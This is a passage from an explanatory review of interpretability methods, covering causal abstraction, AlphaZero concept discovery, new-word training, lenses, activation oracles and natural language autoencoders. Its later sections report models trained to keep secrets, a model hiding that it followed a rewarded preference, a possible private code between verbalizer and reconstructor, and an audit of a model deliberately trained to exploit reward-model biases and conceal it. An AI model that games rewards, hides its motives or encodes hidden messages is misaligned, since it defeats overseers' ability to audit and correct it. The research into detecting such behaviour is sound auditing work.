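The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of the same form in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, one such machine alternates between states A and B. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can use "A" for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the rest. Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine requires.

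Chalmers replies that the mapping must support counterfactuals, so it isn't enough that B happened to follow A once. The rock would have to move from any state labelled A to one labelled B, even if the weather had been different. The same must hold for every rule of the machine, including rules that did not apply during those seven minutes.

This reply doesn't refute Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because swaps already test counterfactuals. Each swap puts the network in a state it wouldn't otherwise have been in, and we then check what follows. The lookup table passes for every possible swap. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop disputes whether counterfactuals can play the role Chalmers gives them in a theory of mind. Counterfactuals are relevant to interpretation, since we want to know what the network would do if something changed, but they aren't sufficient.

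Chalmers also saw that satisfying the right counterfactuals isn't enough to show that a system carries out an algorithm. If a system records all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever it is set, it satisfies all the counterfactuals required for any automaton with the same outward behavior. With such a record and dial, a device that always outputs zero would count as carrying out a long test for prime numbers that also ends by outputting zero. Sutter and colleagues' second assumption plays the same role as the record, because a layer that gives every input its own vector records the input.

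Chalmers also requires the machine's state to have several parts that can vary independently, each matched to a separate region of the physical system. He argues that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could set the value of each part, we would lose the sense that separate components are interacting. His argument applies to neural networks too, because φ maps a whole layer. If we required each step of the algorithm to have its own group of units, as in the toy network, we could no longer use the lookup table.

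But this might also exclude correct interpretations, since a network can spread a concept over many units. Chalmers concedes a similar point about computers, which may move a stored value from one place in memory to another.

He also argued that a false match satisfying the stricter rule would be physically impossible, because every part would need to record the previous state of all the others. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. This reassurance applies less well to neural networks. The theorem avoids the growth by treating each activation as a number with unlimited digits, so a single coordinate can identify the whole input. Real computers round their numbers, which limits how much a coordinate can encode, but the Pythia results show that rounding doesn't prevent false matches in practice.

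### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues ask which mappings between a system and an algorithm we should allow. If we allow any map, we can find whatever algorithm we like in a network. The most common answer is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't work as arbitrary lookup tables. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But linear maps may miss what a network does if it doesn't store its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify this formally.

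Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the unit and the direction have values (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman", where a negative second number produces "is". If we replace only the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two axes with that of "the woman", we get (0, 2), which produces "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the added unit.

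They found such matches in real models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient.

Researchers can also test the map on material that differs from its training data. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, flexible maps failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper. However, it depended on the choice to change the names, and the theory doesn't determine what to change. New test data also might not have exposed the wrong algorithm in the experiment with the two formulas, where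 flexible maps matched both algorithms on inputs that weren't used in training.

Random baselines and control tasks show how much a map or probe can achieve without help from learning, but researchers disagree about what makes a fair control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

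Two reasonable controls can also give conflicting results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real tags. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but a comparison with a randomly weighted model had suggested the opposite.

Controls also have to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's written reasoning, would help it answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by working out a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat this control. Position alone can't explain that result,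 but other untested shortcuts might.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards: matching each variable to a separate group of parts, checking for influences that the map ignores, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that a map that is contrived enough could still pass.

Sutter and colleagues found that rotations identified the right formula in networks with a known algorithm. But they had trained those networks to keep each intermediate result in its own group of units, an especially simple linear arrangement, so rotations were almost bound to succeed. The experiment therefore gives little independent support for restricting the maps, and it can't show whether a language model that developed its own arrangement stores its variables linearly.

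## Chess concepts that had no human name

To match a network to an algorithm, someone first has to write the algorithm and name its intermediate results, but a network may compute things that nobody has named. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good place to look for them because it learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than the best human players. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

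### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues started with concepts chess players already have and expressed each one as a formula that assigns a number to a position. The formula for "the player to move has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and the formula for "mobility" gives a score for how freely the pieces can move. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote more than a hundred others.

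They calculated each concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games, then trained a linear probe to predict it from a layer's activation vector z:

concept ≈ w·z + b

The weights w form a concept vector, a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. The further z extends along it, the more strongly the concept should be present. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at zero.

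Many concepts were hard to predict from the raw position or an untrained network, but easy to predict from the trained network. Accuracy usually began to rise sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference in pieces alone, and the weights settled close to the values players conventionally give the pieces.

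The match with human concepts was inexact. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some very large errors, and in all 12 of those that favoured White, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead through the exchange, whereas Stockfish does this in a different part of the program. The probe for Stockfish's "threats" score became more accurate, then less accurate, as AlphaZero got stronger.

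This kind of probe can find only concepts for which somebody has written a formula or supplied labels. When the researchers instead split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They concluded that their list of concepts covered only the earlier part of the network.

### Concept vectors without labels

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They published a revised version in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

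Their method uses AlphaZero's own choices in place of labels. During its search, the program favours one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assume that some concept accounts for the choice and is more strongly present in the favoured line after every move. If zₜ⁺ is the activation vector after t moves of the favoured line, and zₜ⁻ is the one for a rejected line, they look for a vector v that will

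minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small tends to make most entries zero. The problem is convex, so an answer that no small change can improve is the best answer overall, which is not guaranteed in activation maximization.

Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. The favoured line therefore has to win by some margin, say 1. Suppose a layer has three units:

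| | Favoured line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (6, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 0) |
| After move 2 | (5, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The solution is the concept vector (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first unit. It gives margins of 2 and 1 after the two moves, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.5. The vector (⅓, −⅓, 0) gives a margin of exactly 1 after both moves, but its total is larger, at ⅔.

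For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inequalities for lines that AlphaZero rejected later in the sequence. To focus on ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used 3,974 positions where its final version and a weaker earlier version chose different moves. On average, the final version would score about 68% against the earlier one, counting a draw as half a win.

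The first tests of the approach used concepts with human labels. For a set of strategic themes, the inequalities held for 92% of new examples. Moving AlphaZero's activations along a theme's vector could also make the network solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these directions. The experiment that changed activations involved only themes that people had already named.

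Without labels, finding a vector that fits is much too easy. The layers the researchers used have 16,384 numbers each, and one position supplies fewer than a hundred inequalities, so some vector will almost always satisfy them all. This is a milder form of the problem with flexible maps described in the previous section. Much therefore depends on how the researchers filtered the results.

### Teachable to a network and absent from human games

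The first filter tests whether a concept helps another network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, positions where the favoured line scores higher along that vector than a rejected line. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this "student" to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

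For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less than the students trained on prototypes, both on the concept's positions and on random ones. The prototypes may therefore help partly because they are good general training material, whether or not they share an idea.

The second filter tests whether a concept is novel. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the main directions along which the activation vectors lie. A concept passes if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce its vector more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many directions the researchers use.

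For example, suppose a concept's vector is (1, 1) and each set contributes one direction. If the human direction is (1, 0), its closest multiple to the vector is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), its closest multiple is (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. The concept passes this comparison because AlphaZero's direction gives the smaller error. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

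This tests which positions occur in games, so it is only indirect evidence of what people know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky under time pressure. Schut and colleagues accept that any new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that novelty is hard to establish without a detailed verbal description.

### Four grandmasters

The remaining concepts became puzzles, each consisting of a position and AlphaZero's chosen move. The preprint names the four players who took part but reports their results anonymously. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles of some kind.

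Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. According to Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home. They spent two hours solving the first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and two hours solving a new set on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning wasn't wrong.

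| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The journal version's figures in the last row are inconsistent, because 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The preprint's score of 44% fits 7 of 16, which is a gain of 6 points.

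All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average can't give an ordinary standard error below about 0.32. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

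The more serious problem is that the study had no control group. Every player saw AlphaZero's solutions to related puzzles before solving the second set. Players might have improved through practice, or because the second set happened to be easier. Random assignment can't rule that out with four puzzles per concept. They might also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet, odd-looking move to an attack. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility but argue that players this strong already look for unobvious moves. A fairer comparison would have shown some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as the researchers did with the student networks. Kramnik had co-written the 2022 paper on AlphaZero, so at least one player already knew its style well.

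The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Some puzzles were also poor tests. In one endgame, several moves were good enough to draw, but only AlphaZero's counted as correct.

### A domain without a vocabulary

It is hard to say what the players were learning, as one of the concepts shows. In its first puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, the weakness lets White give up the queen for a long-term advantage. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare the advance of a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of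 the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase, but two of four in the last.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. They warn that this description may be incomplete and that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. Their graph of concepts that tend to occur together links this one to "space" and "recapture", but it contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link isn't very informative.

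The study therefore used chess positions and moves, rather than words, as the domain that people understand. These make sense to a grandmaster, and a set of them can convey an idea that nobody has put into words. Chess teachers do much the same when they set puzzles on a theme. This method satisfies the 2017 definition of interpretation, although a beginner would learn very little from the same puzzles.

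Without a description, however, it is hard to check whether a player has learned the concept the vector represents. The study rejected answers with faulty written reasoning, but two different valid ideas can lead to the same move. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero than that they learned these 13 particular concepts.

### The case for new words

Kim, who worked on both chess studies, has since argued for naming such concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that networks and people divide up the world differently. Familiar words hide the differences. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose output tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The paper suggests writing "sentiment" with a subscript M, for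 machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ from the human idea in ways nobody has studied.

They also think words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and "thing" is so general that it conveys almost no information. A good word is reusable and informative, and it combines with other words.

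Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it its own embedding (the vector that represents it at the input). The researchers put the word into prompts, such as a recipe request followed by "Give me a … answer". They pair each prompt with one response that shows the desired concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second by adjusting only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

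They tried this on Gemma, an open model from Google:

- One new word stood for keeping to a requested length, either 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when the researchers asked in ordinary English, but often did with the new word.
- Another stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of success. Guessing at random would reach 69% after ten guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
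- A third stood for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. The researchers trained it on pairs of Gemma's highest-rated and lowest-rated responses. Asking for an "extremely good" response in this sense gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers wanted the model to follow. Only the third experiment concerns a concept taken from the model. People learned from it that Gemma rates effusive answers high and refusals low, which is easy to say in English.

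A new word also doesn't help readers until they learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did, or from a description. Until then, it is like the text made of unknown words that the 2017 tutorial gives as an example of an unsuitable domain.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model for that description. They trained new words for seven concepts in a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked it for synonyms of each word and asked a series of open questions, such as what responses of this kind are like. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one description.

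Plug-in evaluation checks the results by replacing the new word in a prompt with the synonym or description and measuring whether the responses change in the same way. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary responses and the training examples that the replacement closes. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its "single-sentence answer" word. Gemma's ordinary responses averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Asking for "a lack answer" lowered the average to 15.8, which closes (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the gap.

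These were the scores on 100 new questions:

| Concept | New word | Description | Best of the synonyms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

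"Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently, but to people they seem unrelated to that effect. This complicates attempts to infer a model's concepts from its choice of words, since most readers would misunderstand "lack" even though it is an English word and the test confirms its effect.

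Long descriptions can mislead in the same way. The description for wrong answers called for random words, broken sentences and misspellings. It produced answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a reader would expect gibberish from it rather than ordinary mistakes. The plug-in test shows that a description has the right effect on one measure, but doesn't show that it means the same as the new word.

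People already had names for all seven concepts, but a further experiment came closer to a concept without a name. The researchers trained a new word for responses that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than Gemma's usual response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Nobody tested whether a person could learn to recognise them.

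### Are new words necessary?

One of the objections Hewitt and colleagues answer in their position paper is that machine concepts will converge with human ones as models grow. They reply that models still respond to changes that mean nothing to people, and that superhuman systems should widen the gap. AlphaZero provides evidence for both sides. It arrived at roughly the conventional piece values without human help, but its later layers became harder to describe in Stockfish's terms as it improved. Its concepts may have moved away from human ones, or they may only have become unreadable to a linear probe.

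Different training runs of AlphaZero didn't fully converge. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on a standard opening where experts consider two replies equally good. The four networks gave one of those replies probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. A name for one network's concept might therefore not apply to another network, even one with the same design.

Another objection is that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such maps don't scale well to large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, without understanding it. Barez and colleagues are also unsure whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious failures of AI systems. But these points show only that a map may not be enough. Somebody who invents a word for a concept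 would still need something like a map to find out how the network uses it.

A harder objection to answer is that existing words are enough if we use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be too long to be practical. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it makes them a convenience, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title. The later experiments don't settle the question, because descriptions did nearly as well as new words on average but much worse for the concept of using "like" frequently.

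Vocabulary limits methods that begin with labels, such as McGrath and colleagues' probes, and a concept missing from a fixed list can distort the results for concepts on the list. The search for AlphaZero's concepts avoided this limit by starting from the program's choices of moves. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so it is still unknown whether words could have conveyed the concepts the search found. A direct test would give some players a written description of each concept and others the puzzles.

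## Translating activation vectors into sentences

The grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's concepts as positions and moves because nobody had words for them. A language model, unlike a chess program, turns numbers into words as its last step. Several methods apply this ability to vectors from the middle of the model. They don't need a predefined list of concepts, and the newest can produce several paragraphs about a single vector.

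### The logit lens

A language model predicts one token at a time. It starts with a vector for the current token, and each layer adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *JLence*, a small open-source project that reproduces a later method of this kind, the last step is

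logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

Here h_L is the vector after the last layer, norm rescales it, and W_U is a table of weights with one row per token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this last step to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Suppose the text so far is "The lifeboat returned to the", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Their rows in W_U are (2, 1) for "harbour", (1, 2) for "sea" and (−1, 1) for "garage". If the rescaled vector from a middle layer is (1, 0.5), the logits are 2.5, 2 and −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. The lens's top prediction at this layer is therefore "harbour". Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

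The logit lens can work because all the layers add to the same running total, but a middle layer may not use the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that brings the result closer to the model's final prediction. This gave readable predictions in the earlier layers too, although the correction may do some of the computation that the later layers would otherwise do.

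In July 2026, Anthropic described another successor, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the pattern of activity that makes Anthropic's language model Claude more likely to produce that word at some later point, not necessarily as the next token.

Each of these lenses produces a list of words. If "rabbit" is at the top, the model might be about to write the word, or the vector might carry it for a later line. Unlike a list, a sentence can specify which of these is happening.

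### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activation vectors as part of its input and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, starting each oracle from a copy of the model whose vectors it would interpret.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the vectors came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Early in the oracle's own processing, a program adds each vector v to the oracle's vector h at the matching placeholder:

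h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v but gives it a length of 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the program adds (0, 5) to h and gets (3, 9). The rescaling prevents a vector with very large numbers from outweighing h. The oracle then runs as usual and generates an answer.

Untrained models are bad at this, so Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

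- Some asked about an assistant's instructions. The vectors came from a conversation in which the assistant had, for instance, been told to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone.
- Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive or a statement was true.
- The rest required the oracle to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones the vectors belonged to. These examples need no labels, so any text can supply them.

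One test used 20 versions of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The prompts didn't contain the word, so the oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the input. It had trained only on vectors from ordinary Gemma, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On one of the study's three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than getting the model to continue a phrase like "The secret is…", which doesn't require looking inside the model.

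In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to state these facts from the models' vectors for the sentence "My name is [person's name]". Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered more than 80% of these questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they had learned. The missing information may not have been in those vectors.

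Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained similar oracles, found that simple rewording could move scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

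Training with questions also requires examples where somebody already knows the answer. For most of what a vector may contain, nobody does.

### A round trip through English

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a vector in English, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information needed to identify it. The method therefore doesn't need a set of correct descriptions to compare against.

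Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published this method in May 2026. It has three parts:

- The target model is the one they want to study. Its weights stay fixed, and it supplies the vectors, all from one chosen layer.
- The verbalizer has the same design as the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and includes the vector itself in place of one token's embedding. It responds with four or five short pieces of text.
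- The reconstructor also has the same design, but without the layers after the chosen one. It reads the description and turns its own state at the last token into a vector, using a learned matrix and a constant.

Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the description is already in English, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

Let h be the original vector, scaled to a length of 1, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt vector. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

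L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the vectors. If the error L is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the fraction is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The formula compares only vectors, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true.

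### Warm start and reinforcement learning

Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore trained both models on summaries first. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's vector at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened passage. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the vector and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

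For each summary, the researchers asked Claude for the four or five features that a language model would be using to predict the next token. One passage about Korean court politics broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted in its summary that the name of the dynasty needed completing. But Claude had seen only the passage, not the vector, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

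After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3–0.4. The rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning is necessary because backpropagation can't pass through the choice of words in a description as it does through ordinary arithmetic.

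The reward for a description is the negative squared error of the vector reconstructed from it. Suppose the original vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the first, with an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and (1, 0) from the second, with an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original vectors from the new descriptions.

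By the end of training, the fraction had reached 0.6–0.8 for the three versions of Claude in the study. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For an open model with 27 billion weights, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 powerful GPUs.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. A private code shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor would receive the same reward as good English. This is a realistic concern because in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

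The warm start and a KL penalty during reinforcement learning keep the text readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word move away from those it had after the warm start. The final descriptions still have the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings.

Readable English could also contain a private code, for instance in the choice between synonyms. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. It fell much more when they condensed the descriptions or removed contradictions. They expected this because such changes remove information, but the larger drop also suggests that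 some of the contradictory claims helped the reconstructor.

It is harder to make the descriptions true than to make them readable. Šekrst and Geld give an example in which a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reward. A false claim lowers the reward only if its wording moves the rebuilt vector away from the original.

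In the 2017 sense, these descriptions are interpretations rather than explanations, and one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' investigations illustrates the difference. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered a prompt that mentioned vodka in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions had suggested what the model was representing, but the researchers had to change the input to test whether "vodka" was responsible.

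The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose real native language was Russian, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found the cause, which was training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is good evidence that the method can give investigators useful leads, whether or not each description was accurate.

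### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to use it to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, suggesting that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Earlier research had found the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 using other methods.

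They edited this description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers subtracted the original version's vector from the edited one's to get a difference Δ. They then added this to the model's own vector h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

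The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Using the difference between two rebuilt vectors also cancels errors they share. When the researchers instead replaced the model's vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where the earlier research had located the planning.

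Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely without changing the model's plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a vector from the end of the formula and added the resulting difference to the model's vector. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect.

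Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to such an instruction whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Šekrst and Geld's reading seems safer, especially as the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

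### Looking for a hidden motivation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help with auditing, or investigating a model for hidden faults. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately given a bad motivation. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to exploit many of these preferences and conceal this.

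The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours came from what the model had learned about reward models' preferences. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Auditors without these autoencoders succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

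This is a clear improvement, though the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditors found. Mostly, they helped auditors connect a behaviour they had already seen, such as the chocolate, to the idea of reward models. A change in grading may also have raised the success rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

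It is less clear where the information came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information from the fictional study. When it wrote about reward models, it may have drawn more on its weights than on the vector. This makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a particular vector contained the motivation.

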